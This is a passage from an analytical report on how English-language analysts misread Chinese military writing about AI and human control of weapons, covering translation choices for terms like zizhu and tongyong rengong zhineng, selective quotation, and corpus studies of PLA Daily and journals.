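Even as a forecast, the remark has less to do with human control than it appears to. Zeng was predicting where people would be, at least in the words that Allen relayed. On a battlefield without soldiers, operators in a distant bunker could still approve every shot a drone fires. The prediction in Peck's story that human fighters would leave the front line is also about where people would be, and it too leaves open whether they would decide whom a weapon attacks.

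### American ideas in Chinese articles

Chinese military authors often write about the American armed forces, and foreign readers sometimes mistake these descriptions for Chinese plans. The mistake is especially easy to make about autonomy because the two militaries use much the same vocabulary. Kania judged that the PLA had adapted its terms for human-machine cooperation mainly from American writings, without necessarily defining them clearly.

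PLA authors analyzed American programs, including Deep Green, which DARPA ran in the mid-2000s. It was meant to help commanders in battle by generating possible courses of action, evaluating them and predicting the results. Hu Xiaofeng, the NDU professor who later co-wrote the essay on AGI, discussed it at length in a 2016 lecture on making command systems intelligent. A reader who saw a few translated sentences about software that predicts an enemy's moves might think Hu was describing a Chinese system.

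Pang Hongliang, another NDU professor, wrote in *PLA Daily* in January 2016 that a revolution in intelligentized warfare was beginning. Kania cites the article as evidence that PLA researchers were following the Third Offset, the Pentagon's effort to keep its military lead through robotics, autonomy and AI. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, published by the Washington think tank CSBA, also notes that the Chinese term "algorithmic warfare" resembles a phrase used by Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who promoted the Third Offset. But it presents what Chinese theorists write as what "PLA strategists" believe, so a reader could conclude that the PLA had invented the concept and agreed on it.

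Ignoring everything that a Chinese author borrowed would be just as wrong. A paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution argues that China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the PLA's priorities. An officer may describe an American program as a warning, a model or a target, and the PLA may then build something like it. Such an essay is good evidence that PLA researchers know about the program. To tell whether the author wants China to copy it, a reader has to check whether the American military or "our army" is acting in each sentence, and whether the author ends with recommendations.

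The confusion could also make the PLA look more cautious than it is. A Chinese article that describes the Pentagon's rules on human judgment in the use of force might include several sentences on what commanders must do. If someone quoted those sentences without the American context, readers would mistake them for a strict Chinese rule on human control.

### Forecasts read as capabilities

Mattis's warning that PLA publications blur what the PLA has and what it wants applies especially to AI, since so much of the writing is about the future. A March 2025 article from FPRI, an American think tank, describes China's "reliance on AI-driven command structures" as already a source of risk (FPRI 2025). Yet Nouwens concluded the same year that nobody could accurately measure how far AI had spread through the PLA. The FPRI article also cites a warning in *PLA Daily* that autonomous decision-making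 may struggle where combat needs human intuition. It thus treats a Chinese author's warning against depending on machines as evidence that the PLA already depends on them.

Selective quotation can also leave out what an author says about the present. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organization, published a paper that forecasts an era of "flash wars", in which fighting between autonomous systems "might be the only way out". Shortly before that, the paper says that existing systems have little intelligence and that autonomous engagement is usually the last option. Quoting only the phrase "flash wars" would omit both the future timeframe and the qualifier "might".

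PLA authors themselves distinguish a technology from the ability to fight with it. An article that PLA Daily published in October 2026, whose title means "Military Rules before Algorithms", begins by saying that a technological advantage does not automatically become combat capability. It argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when armies also changed their organization, tactics and command. By that standard, a Chinese laboratory could demonstrate a drone that selects its own targets years before any unit could use it in battle, and an essay might predict the drone years before the demonstration.

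### When an idea does climb

The best reason to take speculative essays seriously is that some of their ideas later become official. Intelligentization is the clearest example, and Kania's endnotes document most of its early steps.

| Date | Text | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Pang Hongliang's book on intelligentized warfare | One author |
| April 2016 | Summary of the AlphaGo workshop in *China Military Science* | Participants from three PLA institutions |
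| August 2016 | Article in the Party journal *Qiushi* urging the use of AI in command | The CMC's Joint Staff Department |
| July 2017 | National AI plan, which includes support for military command decisions | The State Council, China's cabinet |
| October 2017 | Report to the Party congress calling for faster intelligentization | Xi Jinping |
| July 2019 | Defense white paper, which treats intelligentized war as still emerging | The Chinese government |

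A foreign analyst who had dismissed Pang's book as one professor's fantasy would have missed an early sign of the PLA's direction. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defense website, a debate among Chinese military authors in the early 2000s had also laid the foundations for the PLA's doctrine on informationized warfare. The article's author expects the present debate on intelligentized warfare to matter as well, but warns that the Chinese military is "not a hive mind" and that analysts must distinguish guidance by the central leadership from dissent or consensus among officers.

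This is a good reason to read the essays, but not to call them doctrine. About fifteen years passed between Pang's book and Xi's report, and for most of that time the PLA had not adopted intelligentization as a goal. The steps in the table also don't prove that Pang or any other essayist persuaded the leadership. The Third Offset and AlphaGo could have influenced the theorists and the CMC separately.

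People also remember the ideas that succeeded. The PLA's own press published *Light Warfare* the year before Chen's essay, but light warfare is not among the PLA's three stages of modernization. Nobody has counted how many such concepts never got beyond an essay or a book, so readers can't judge from the success of intelligentization how likely the next concept is to be adopted.

The leadership adopted only the most general part of the idea, that AI will matter greatly in war and that the PLA should hurry to use it. The national AI plan describes AI as a support for command decisions, whereas Chen predicted that people would have to give most decisions up. An official text that calls for intelligentization therefore gives no official backing to the singularity, even though the same people often wrote about both.

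Several kinds of evidence would show that the singularity idea was moving toward doctrine. Writers at other institutions might develop it instead of repeating Chen. A CMC department might write about it under its own name, as the Joint Staff Department did about AI in 2016. It might appear in a textbook, or in the PLA's dictionary with an agreed definition. Official reports of tests under the 2026 regulations on military theory would also be evidence. In November 2026 PLA Daily ran an article on using AI to help put military theory into practice, which suggests that such work was still going on.

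Engineering and purchasing records might reveal more than any of these texts. A 2016 patent by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology covers a system that lets one person control several drones. Kania noticed that the patent used the distinction between humans in the loop and on the loop, so by then that idea had moved from theory into design. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the PLA's published requests for proposals, which are surprisingly explicit about sensitive technology such as systems for recognizing people by their walk. A request for a drone that must keep attacking after it loses contact with its operator would be much stronger evidence than another essay on machine-speed war, though it would still show only what the PLA wanted to buy.

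The people who write the rules can also consider an idea and reject it. If a future PLA regulation required commanders to keep approving attacks however fast combat became, it would show that the CMC had taken Chen's forecast seriously and decided against acting on it.

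## Which translation choices change what a text says about human control?

A translator can make a Chinese proposal read as policy. The Chinese words for control, autonomy and doctrine rarely match a single English word, so the translator has to choose one. Chinese authors also often leave out the subject or the "should" that an English sentence needs, and the translator has to fill the gap. Readers usually can't see where the translator made these choices.

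American and Chinese specialists ran into this problem in unofficial talks on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), the participants realized early on that they could not understand each other precisely without shared definitions. The Americans wrote Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and the Chinese wrote Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), instead of trying to write a common glossary. Neither document binds a government or an army, but together they show where specialists on the two sides use similar words differently.

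### Intelligent, unmanned, automatic and autonomous

In *zhinenghua* (智能化), *zhineng* refers to artificial intelligence, and *hua* marks a process, like the English "-ization". The official English version of China's 2015 defense white paper used "smart", which makes many readers think of guided bombs. The 2019 white paper used "intelligent", but "intelligent warfare" can sound like war in which machines do the thinking. "Intelligentized" is awkward, but readers can tell that it is a technical term and that they need a definition.

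China's five-year plan of March 2026 uses the word *zhinenghua* (智能化) for a civilian trend. EUCLERA's *15th Five-Year Plan*, an EU project's translation, translates it as "intelligentization", while *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual AI translation, uses "intelligence development". In a military text, "intelligence development" would look like a reference to spying, for which Chinese has a separate word, *qingbao* (情报).

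*Wuren* (无人) literally means "no person", and translators render it as "unmanned" or "uncrewed". In both glossaries, the term means only that no operator is on board, but "unmanned warfare" sounds like war without people.

*Zidong* (自动) means "automatic". The Chinese experts define automatic control as operation in a predetermined pattern without direct human intervention, and autonomous control as a system making its own decisions in an unstructured environment. The Americans make roughly the same distinction. A translator who renders *zidong* as "autonomous" therefore describes a machine that follows a predetermined pattern as one that makes its own decisions. The mistake is easy to make. In their English text, the CISS experts themselves describe automatic control as an "autonomous operation" of machines.

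*Zizhu* (自主), the usual word for "autonomous", causes the most trouble because officials also use it to mean national self-reliance. *Zizhu kekong* (自主可控) describes chips and software that China can make and manage without depending on foreigners. EUCLERA translates the phrase as "independent, controllable", the AI version as "autonomous and controllable", and CSET, in its translation of a Politburo meeting summary, as "autonomously controllable", with the Chinese in brackets. A reader who came across "autonomous and controllable" military equipment could easily conclude that the PLA wants autonomous weapons under human control, when the author may only have meant equipment made without foreign parts.

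### Control, controllable and the loop

*Kongzhi* (控制) can describe a person steering a machine, a commander directing troops or a government containing a crisis. In the CISS glossary, command and control systems let commanders direct and restrict troops, operations and weapon systems. The American experts distinguish command, the authority to tell someone what to do, from control, the act of telling them. Staff or systems often exercise control on a commander's behalf without holding that authority. So a Chinese sentence about the commander's "control" may mean only that a headquarters directs the operation, not that anyone approves each shot.

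*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable". A weapon can be controllable whether or not anybody is controlling it. A translator who writes "under control" instead turns a statement about the weapon's design into a claim about how crews use it.

A translator who renders plain "human control" (人类控制) in a PLA article as "meaningful human control" assigns the author a position in a debate the author may never have joined. The CISS experts note that scholars coined the longer phrase and that it is not an official military term. They take it to mean that people confirm the critical steps, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike. The American definition requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the action is lawful, and have proper training on a tested weapon. The Chinese reading is arguably stricter, because an operator might meet all the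 American conditions and still launch a weapon that later picks its own target. But that reading comes from a few experts in an unofficial dialogue.

Chinese distinguishes a human in, on or out of the loop by the last character added to *ren zai huilu* (人在回路), which is *zhong* (中) for in, *shang* (上) for on and *wai* (外) for out. Chinese authors often drop that character, and translators render the short form as "human in the loop". The short form may mean that a person approves each action, or only that a person has some part in the process. Engineers also use it for missiles that an operator steers by video link, and for simulators with a live person at the controls. A paper about such a simulator contains no information about who may fire a weapon.

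Some authors use *huan* (环, "ring") instead of *huilu*. In their essay on AGI, Rong and Hu contrast *ren zai huan nei* (人在环内, "human inside the loop") with *ren zai huan wai* (人在环外, "human outside the loop"). This wording leaves out the middle position, which most of the practical argument is about, so they seem to offer a choice between full oversight and complete autonomy.

### Deterrence, "science" and "doctrine"

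In English, deterring someone means discouraging them from acting. *Weishe* (威慑) can be broader. The *Science of Military Strategy* that AMS published in English in 2005 also includes persuading an opponent to do something, which Western theorists call compellence. An author who wants autonomous swarms for *weishe* might mean to discourage an attack on China or to force another government to give in. Some authors specify which they mean. Rong and Hu, for example, define deterrence in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* as the ability to intimidate an adversary and prevent it from acting, so the ordinary English word fits.

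*Xue* (学) at the end of a title means a field of study, so *Zhanlüe xue* (战略学) could be "Strategic Studies" as easily as "The Science of Military Strategy". "Science" makes the contents sound like tested results, whereas "studies" suggests a course, which is closer to how the NDU uses its book. Still, "science" isn't a mistake, because AMS chose the word for its own English edition and PLA theorists do believe that war has laws that people can discover.

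English-speaking analysts use "doctrine" for an even wider range of Chinese terms. The last column shows what each word usually implies about a text's standing.

| Chinese | Closer English | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| *tiaoling* (条令) | Regulations | Binding on the units they cover |
| *gangyao* (纲要) | Outline | Binding if the CMC issues it |
| *fangzhen* (方针) | Guidelines | Binding but general, if they come from the leadership |
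| *zhanfa* (战法) | Operational methods | Anything from a drilled tactic to a suggestion |
| *lilun* (理论) | Theory | None by itself |
| *sixiang* (思想) | Thought | Very high for Xi's, very low for a lecturer's |
| *xueshuo* (学说) | A body of theory | Often refers to a foreign army's doctrine |

Specialists such as Morris, who counts even dictionaries as "doctrinal texts", know which kind of book they mean. But other readers who see that a "doctrinal text" discusses autonomous weapons will probably imagine a *tiaoling*.

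Titles cause a similar problem. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* contains the Party leadership's instructions for the 2026 five-year plan, which the government would not have felt free to ignore. "Proposal" makes them sound optional, as does "Recommendations", which the translator notes is the word used in Xinhua's English version.

### Missing verbs and missing subjects

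Chinese verbs have no tense, and a sentence can be complete without a subject. Here is an invented example from an imaginary article on drones:

通信中断后,自主选择目标。

Word for word, this is "after communications break off, autonomously select targets". An English translator will almost certainly add a helping verb, and there are three obvious candidates:

- "Drones **can** select targets themselves if communications fail." This is about ability, or perhaps permission.
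- "Drones **should** select targets themselves if communications fail." This is a proposal.
- "Drones **will** select targets themselves if communications fail." This is either a forecast or a plan.

The Chinese sentence has no subject, so the translator also added "drones". Another translator might write "we will let drones select targets" or "the PLA's drones will select targets", which makes it appear that the armed forces have made a decision. The missing subject might also be a unit of soldiers, because PLA officers use *zizhu* for a unit that acts on its own initiative. If the preceding sentence was about an infantry company, the author means that a captain who has lost touch with headquarters should choose the targets, so a human would still be in control, though a more junior one.

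The rest of the article would usually settle the question, but foreign readers often see only one sentence, quoted in a news story or a footnote, after a translator has added a subject and a helping verb.

The modal words that Chinese authors do use also need careful translation. *Neng* (能) refers to ability. *Ke* (可) can mean ability or permission, and a similar ambiguity caused the confusion over whether China "can" launch on warning. *Jiang* (将) marks the future. *Yingdang* (应当) means "ought to" in an essay, but in a law or regulation it is binding, like "shall" in an English statute. If the PLA ever published a rule that operators *yingdang* confirm each target, translating the word as "should" would make a binding requirement look like advice.

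*Yao* (要) can mean "should", "must", "need to" or "is going to". The official summary of an April 2023 Politburo meeting included the words *yao zhongshi tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan* (要重视通用人工智能发展). In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide translated this as "importance should be attached to" the development of general artificial intelligence. He put "The meeting pointed out that" in square brackets because those words were not in the passage he was translating.

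Other reports were less careful. The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) reported that China "should attach importance to" it. In South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, China must "pay attention to" it. Both newspapers added "China", and the second also used the stronger "must", though both kept these additions outside the quotation marks. The headline of ChinaTalk's newsletter on the meeting, *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, attributed a collective statement to Xi. In the part about risk, the newsletter also translated *zhongshi* ("attach importance to") as "prioritizing", although a government can attach importance to many things without putting any of them first.

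EUCLERA's translation of the 2026 plan repeatedly adds "We will," while the AI translation leaves the subjects out, which makes every sentence read like an order. Adding "We will" is natural in a government plan because the government is the speaker, but in a PLA professor's essay it would turn the professor's wishes into the PLA's promises.

A bigger difference comes from *lunzheng* (论证), which means examining the case for something. In EUCLERA's version of the plan, the government will conduct feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. The AI version translates this as "demonstration and construction", which implies that the government plans to build the clusters rather than study whether to build them.

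### Artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI?

The best-documented translation dispute in this field concerns the Politburo's phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Tongyong* means "general" or "for general use". Heide lists three renderings that translators choose between, depending on context: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The first usually means a machine that can match people at most mental work. The last can mean a model already on sale for writing letters and summarizing reports. If a PLA author wants this kind of AI in a headquarters, the proposal could be for a machine that acts as a commander or for one that helps staff with paperwork, depending on the reading.

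Matthew Johnson made the strongest case for the first reading in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025). He argued that Beijing was pursuing AGI as well as spreading existing AI through the economy, and that it saw the two goals as supporting each other. Many analysts thought it cared mainly about spreading existing AI. In Johnson's account, AGI began as an implicit aim in the 2017 national AI plan, moved into local programs from 2020, and was part of national planning by August 2025.

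The translator of Rong and Hu's essay objected that Johnson had not adequately addressed the ambiguity, and that much of his evidence fitted general-purpose AI better. The translator also cited two researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Kyle Chan of RAND, who found little sign that China's central government was pursuing AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into the defense sector.

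The objection holds up well against most of Johnson's evidence:

- The 2017 plan mentions "data-driven" *tongyong rengong zhineng* "mathematical models and theory". *Tongyong* could belong with "models", which would make them general-purpose mathematical models for AI. Johnson himself writes later that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use the term for AGI by name.
- In December 2023, Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for applying *tongyong rengong zhineng*. More than 120 companies took part in the first, and more than 300 project teams in the second. They can't have been applying a machine with human-level abilities, because there wasn't one.
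- In June 2025 the industry ministry called for coordinating "general large models" (通用大模型) with industry-specific ones. The contrast with "industry-specific" shows that "general" here means general-purpose. Johnson nevertheless concluded that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy.
- Xi's Politburo session of April 2025 has no ambiguous term to argue about. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the official summary mentions neither AGI nor general-purpose AI. Johnson read it as a tacit endorsement of AGI, which is an inference about Xi's intentions that no dictionary can confirm.

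Other evidence supports Johnson. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city helped set up in 2020, aims to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. In 2023 the city called for "new paths" to *tongyong rengong zhineng* through robots and brain-inspired systems, which sounds like research toward something that does not exist yet. Some Chinese officials were clearly paying for AGI research. But Johnson mistakenly counted nearly every other use of "general" as part of the same effort.

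William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET deny that the term is ambiguous. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview for The Diplomat, they told Kuo that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms interchangeable. Authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The term's history also supports their view, since Pei Wang, a colleague of the researcher who popularized "AGI", proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* accordingly translates the term as AGI, which it defines as matching or exceeding human skill at most mental operations.

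Their evidence is strong for scientists, who know the English literature and often write for people who do, but weaker for officials. The industry ministry used *tongyong* in its everyday sense, and *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, explained the Politburo's phrase as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Many people would have described ChatGPT that way in 2023. Readers also cannot use the words that scientists put in brackets to tell what an official meant in a document without them.

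A clause in the 2026 plan about exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng* revived the argument. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. A reply to the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the Chinese phrase had been in the country's AI plans since 2017 and probably meant general-purpose AI.

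The next sentence of the plan contrasts "general large models" with industry-specific ones, which favors the general-purpose reading. But a government has little need to explore paths to something its companies already sell, so AGI is probably the better reading of this clause. Even if the clause does mean AGI, "explore" commits the government to very little. EUCLERA translated this as "actively exploring", although the Chinese has no word for "actively".

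Some authors make their meaning clear by using the English abbreviation. Rong and Hu give the Chinese term once, with "AGI" in brackets, and write only "AGI" after that. Their translator took this to mean that they were discussing AI that could transform war, and the editors confirm it in their introduction, which describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. In the afterword to the same article, the column editor, Ye Chaoyang, used the Chinese term without the abbreviation, so the translator switched to "general-purpose AI" there. The same newspaper page could therefore contain both meanings. The abbreviation clarifies only what Rong and Hu meant, though, and other PLA authors who use the Chinese term may mean something much more ordinary.

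### What machine translation can and cannot do

In 2026 anyone can use AI to get a fluent English version of a long Chinese document within minutes. This partly makes up for the loss of the American government's public translations. The AI version of the five-year plan conveys most of the plan's content and is sometimes more exact than EUCLERA's. For example, EUCLERA added "language" to the Chinese term "general large models", making it "general-purpose large language models", while the AI version did not.

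A large model (大模型) need not be a language model or generate anything, so translating the term as "large language model" can change its meaning. In Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, Haver counted a "large model" as generative only when other information confirmed it. A translator who adds "language" makes that judgment for the reader without checking for such information.

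The AI version does badly on compressed terms, which Chinese officials and officers use often. The plan calls for building the second line of *Chuanqi dongsong* (川气东送), a pipeline that carries gas east from Sichuan, but the AI version calls it a "China-Russia" pipeline. A reader would think that China had committed to a major project with Russia, when the same sentence lists the real central China-Russia pipeline as still at the preparatory stage. The AI version also moves the end of an expressway from Maoming, a city in Guangdong, to Macao; the road actually runs from Baotou to Maoming. These errors are hard to spot because the English is smooth, whereas the clumsy output of older software made people suspicious.

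Military writing contains many similarly compressed terms. *Chada yiti* (察打一体), literally "scout-strike in one body", is the standard label for a drone that carries both cameras and missiles, like the American Predator. The label describes only what the drone carries, not who decides when it fires. A literal translation such as "integrated detection and attack" could wrongly suggest that the drone attacks whatever it detects.

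No published test seems to score machine translation on Chinese military texts, so the error rate is unknown. General translation scores would not help much, because a sentence with "will" in place of "should" can still score well. In a useful test, PLA specialists would check whether English translations of a few hundred sentences about weapons and command keep the original subject, strength of obligation and type of autonomy.

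Morris wants people to judge a text's standing and to keep the translation of key terms consistent. The second is a weaker reason to employ them, because a user can give an AI model a glossary to follow, and human specialists have not agreed on how to use "doctrine". His case for having people judge standing is stronger, because even a perfect translation of an essay on swarms would not show whether the PLA's operations staff had ever seen it. An AI model could help look up the author's post, but it can't find a record of clearance that the PLA never published.

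### A working practice

People who don't read Chinese can still avoid most of these mistakes.

1. **Cite the original term.** The first time a contested word appears, give the characters after the English, as CSET does with 自主可控. A reader who knows Chinese can then check the choice, and anyone else can paste the characters into a dictionary. Put any subject you add in square brackets, as Heide does.
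2. **Keep one rendering.** If *zizhu* is "autonomous" on one page and "independent" on the next, readers will think that the author changed the subject. Where the Chinese word really does change meaning, say so. The translator of Rong and Hu's essay did this in a note on the afterword.
3. **Compare two translations.** Where they agree, the meaning is usually safe, unless one translator copied the other or both used the same software. Where they differ, go back to the Chinese. Anyone who set EUCLERA's "feasibility studies" beside the AI version's "demonstration and construction" would know to ask about *lunzheng*. The Washington think tank CSIS makes checking easier by offering its translations side by side with the originals, including one of the April 2025 Politburo summary that CSET also translated.

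Under these rules, the invented sentence about drones would read "After communications break off, [subject and modal not stated] autonomously (自主) select targets." This wording is awkward, but it keeps readers from mistaking the sentence for an order from the CMC.

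## How do selection and counting shape the conclusion?

An accurate translation can still mislead if the translator picked an unusual article. Chinese authors disagree so widely about how much machines should decide that anyone with a conclusion in mind can find quotations to support it. Corpus studies, which code or count what authors wrote across a defined set of texts, are the usual remedy and are more reliable than a handful of quotations. But researchers still have to choose the texts and decide what to count, and those choices explain much of the difference between their findings.

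### Five articles out of fifty

In a hypothetical example, an analyst reads 50 Chinese articles about AI and command. Five predict that machines will replace commanders, and the other 45 predict that commanders will stay. The analyst writes that Chinese military thinkers expect machines to replace commanders, citing the five articles and never mentioning the other 45.

Every citation is accurate, so a reader who looks up all five will find the prediction each time and will probably trust the analyst more. "Some Chinese military thinkers" would be safer wording, but it would be just as true of 45 authors as of five, so the reader needs both numbers, the five and the 50.

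This can also happen without any intention to mislead. If translators put all five dramatic articles into English but only five of the others, people who rely on English will think Chinese opinion is evenly split. Someone who reads ten of the 50 articles at random has about a 31% chance of missing all five dramatic ones, and could then honestly report finding no Chinese author who expects machines to take over.

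CSBA opens its essay on Chinese military theorists with one author who thinks Star Wars will "become a reality" and another who expects the fantasies of "mythological fiction" to come true. The essay includes a caution that such writings are not authoritative, and later covers themes that many theorists share. But most readers will remember the Star Wars quotation, and neither quotation shows how typical its author is.

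A one-sided selection of papers can be enough to refute a general claim. In an interview with Lawfare, a website on national security law, Bresnick recalled hearing that China did not care about AI risks as much as the United States did. Unsatisfied with the reasons people gave him, he spent about six months reading Chinese journal articles. A few dozen papers by worried Chinese experts are enough to refute the idea that Chinese experts ignore the risks, but they cannot show what share of experts worry or whether they worry as much as Americans do.

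### One article behind several reports

Circular citation, in which writers cite one another or all cite the same text, can make one source look like several. The Indian news outlets The Week and DT Next both covered the *PLA Daily* article of New Year's Eve 2024 on AI and human judgment, and both reported that AI must "work in tandem with human decision-makers to optimise command effectiveness". Two translators would be very unlikely to choose the same ten words, so both stories almost certainly draw on one English version. A reader who found both stories and the *South China Morning Post* report that The Week relied on might think that three sources agreed, when all three depend on one Chinese article.

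Research papers can have the same problem, as the "battlefield singularity" showed. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) refers to Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey of 52 articles. Referring to the survey is good practice, but anyone who cites both Stokes and the survey as evidence of Chinese opinion may be counting the same 52 articles twice.

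A larger study can also depend heavily on a single work. For *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) coded Chinese books, journal articles and newspaper pieces from 2014 to October 2024 to identify the "core assumptions" of Chinese thinking. In describing their method, they do not say how many Chinese texts they used. For the path to full autonomy, they rely repeatedly on a 2021 work by Hu and Sun, who expected AI to handle routine tasks until about 2030, and drones and small swarms to fight increasingly outside their commanders' loop around 2050. Hu and Sun expected artificial general intelligence to command whole formations at some undefined later date. Puranen and Kukkola attribute the dates to Hu and Sun and mention that other timelines exist, but a hurried reader could easily cite their article as proof that the Chinese military plans to take people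 out of the loop by 2050.

The way to avoid this is to trace every English report to its Chinese text and count only the Chinese texts.

### What the corpus studies gathered

Seven corpus studies come up most often in this debate. The oldest is a 2020 CSET brief, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) is a Lancaster University study published in *International Affairs*. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review of PLA journals. Several of the studies draw on CNKI, China's largest academic database.

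| Study | Texts and dates | Venues | Method | Finding on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (2020) | 58 articles, 2016–2020 | Journals | Sorts arguments about capabilities and strategic stability | None among its key findings |
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) | 52 articles, October 2017 to December 2020 | Media, about three-quarters of it PLA-affiliated | Summarizes views by theme | Most keep people in command; a minority expects machines to replace them |
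| Bresnick (2024) | 59 articles out of 130, 2020–2022 | Journals in CNKI | Close reading of papers that discuss obstacles | Some authors fear losing control; no share given |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) | 140 articles, 1988–2022 | Journals in CNKI | Reading and word counts | Not coded |
| Takagi (2025) | About 370 articles from 2023, 132 of them on AI | *PLA Daily* theory articles | Sorts a full year of articles by theme | Reports both views without counting them |
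| Wang and colleagues (2026) | More than 100 articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 mostly technical journals, plus news media | Follows leads from journal to journal; keyword search for news | No count; little on "uncontrolled AI agency" |
| Lim (2026) | More than 145,000 articles, January 2018 to June 2026 | *PLA Daily* | Keyword rules | Articles asserting the commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025 |

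Four of these studies use no text later than 2022, so they record an earlier debate. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the PLA began writing about DeepSeek's models later still. The dates matter because many authors had doubts about the machines of their day. The authors Bresnick studied called AI "weak" and thought it best suited to narrow tasks with clear limits. An officer who opposed automated command in 2021 because AI was too weak might accept it now, but one who objected that a machine cannot be held accountable for a death has no such reason to change position. A study that counts both as supporters of human control loses the information most useful for predicting what they think today.

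The studies also overlap in their sources, so when two of them agree, their findings are not necessarily independent. Pollpeter and Kerrigan took 69% of their articles from *PLA Daily*, nearly all from years that Lim's corpus covers, so many of the same articles are probably in both. Bresnick and the Lancaster study both used CNKI for 2020 to 2022.

Bresnick and the Lancaster study differ on the mood of the debate. In the Lancaster sample, authors overwhelmingly urged China to hurry. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few exceptions, warning that AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Bresnick, by contrast, found many experts with misgivings about trusting AI in combat. Selection probably explains most of the difference. The Lancaster study covers every article with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title, and people who write general articles under such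 titles tend to be enthusiasts. Bresnick started with 130 relevant articles and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI, which were naturally written by people worried about those obstacles.

Even the 59 do not show how many authors worried about human control, because the obstacles also included poor sensors and slow communications. Bresnick's two examples under "controllability" are an author who wanted restrictions on deploying military AI and another who feared that people might not be able to control AI systems completely.

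Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation or to AI escaping control. A few years earlier, most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought new technology could make war more likely or harder to limit. The choice of journals is a simpler explanation for this difference than a loss of interest among PLA authors. The RAND list includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and an engineer writing there about a missile's field of view has no reason to discuss who may fire it. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA authors may not appreciate the risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians. They do not suggest that the articles might be in open journals outside their list, although they offer that explanation for the shortage of articles on military medicine.

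Wang and colleagues also argue that their journals give a meaningful picture of PLA research because the findings match the PLA's stated goals. That reasoning is weak because a sample made up mostly of computing and engineering journals would match a goal of building AI into weapons and command systems whether or not other PLA researchers were writing about something else. They openly acknowledge that they could read some articles only as abstracts and had no good way to judge which articles mattered most.

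Takagi, a Japanese colonel, has the cleanest design among the smaller studies, because he took every military theory article that *PLA Daily* published in one year instead of picking interesting ones. AI came up in 132 of about 370, or 36%. He counted 40 articles on military decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons, but he didn't report how many writers held each view on human control. Some wrote that people would remain the "supreme rulers of the battlefield" for the foreseeable future. Others expected AI first to assist commanders, then to write whole operational plans, and finally to dominate decisions in battle. He also studied the year after ChatGPT appeared, when editors had an obvious reason to print articles about what such systems might do.

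### How Pollpeter and Kerrigan's authors divide

Among the older studies, the CNA survey by Pollpeter and Kerrigan has the most direct findings on human control. Those findings differ by level of war, so the summary people often give, "most Chinese writers want humans in command", is accurate but incomplete.

Most authors expected people to stay in charge at the strategic level but accepted much looser control at the tactical level, where weapons are fired. A minority expected machines to eventually replace human decision-makers altogether. The majority view is therefore reassuring about human control over starting or directing a war, but much less so about human approval of individual shots.

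Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite the same three articles, by Li Minghai, Chai Shan and He Lei, as evidence for both the majority and the minority view. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because an author can expect commanders to keep control for now and lose it later, or to keep control of the campaign but lose control of the dogfight. But the two groups overlap, so nobody can turn "most" and "a minority" into numbers of authors. In their summary, Pollpeter and Kerrigan also attribute several other findings to "some PRC writers" without giving a figure.

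At least one footnote is wrong. The note for an article on strict human control leads to an unrelated chapter about overseas Chinese, so a reader can't use it to find the article. One wrong note among so many does not discredit the survey, but a corpus study should include a full list of its texts so that readers can quickly find an article even when its note is wrong.

About 36 of the 52 articles came from *PLA Daily*, so "Chinese writers" in this survey mostly means people whose work that newspaper's editors accepted between late 2017 and the end of 2020.

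### Lim's count of PLA Daily

Lim has by far the largest corpus, and it runs to June 2026. From more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles, he drew a subset of about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control. He searched the full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as asserting the commander's authority only if it stated outright that a human commander, not a machine, makes the final decision or answers for it. His sample phrases are "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop". No person or automated classifier assigned the categories.

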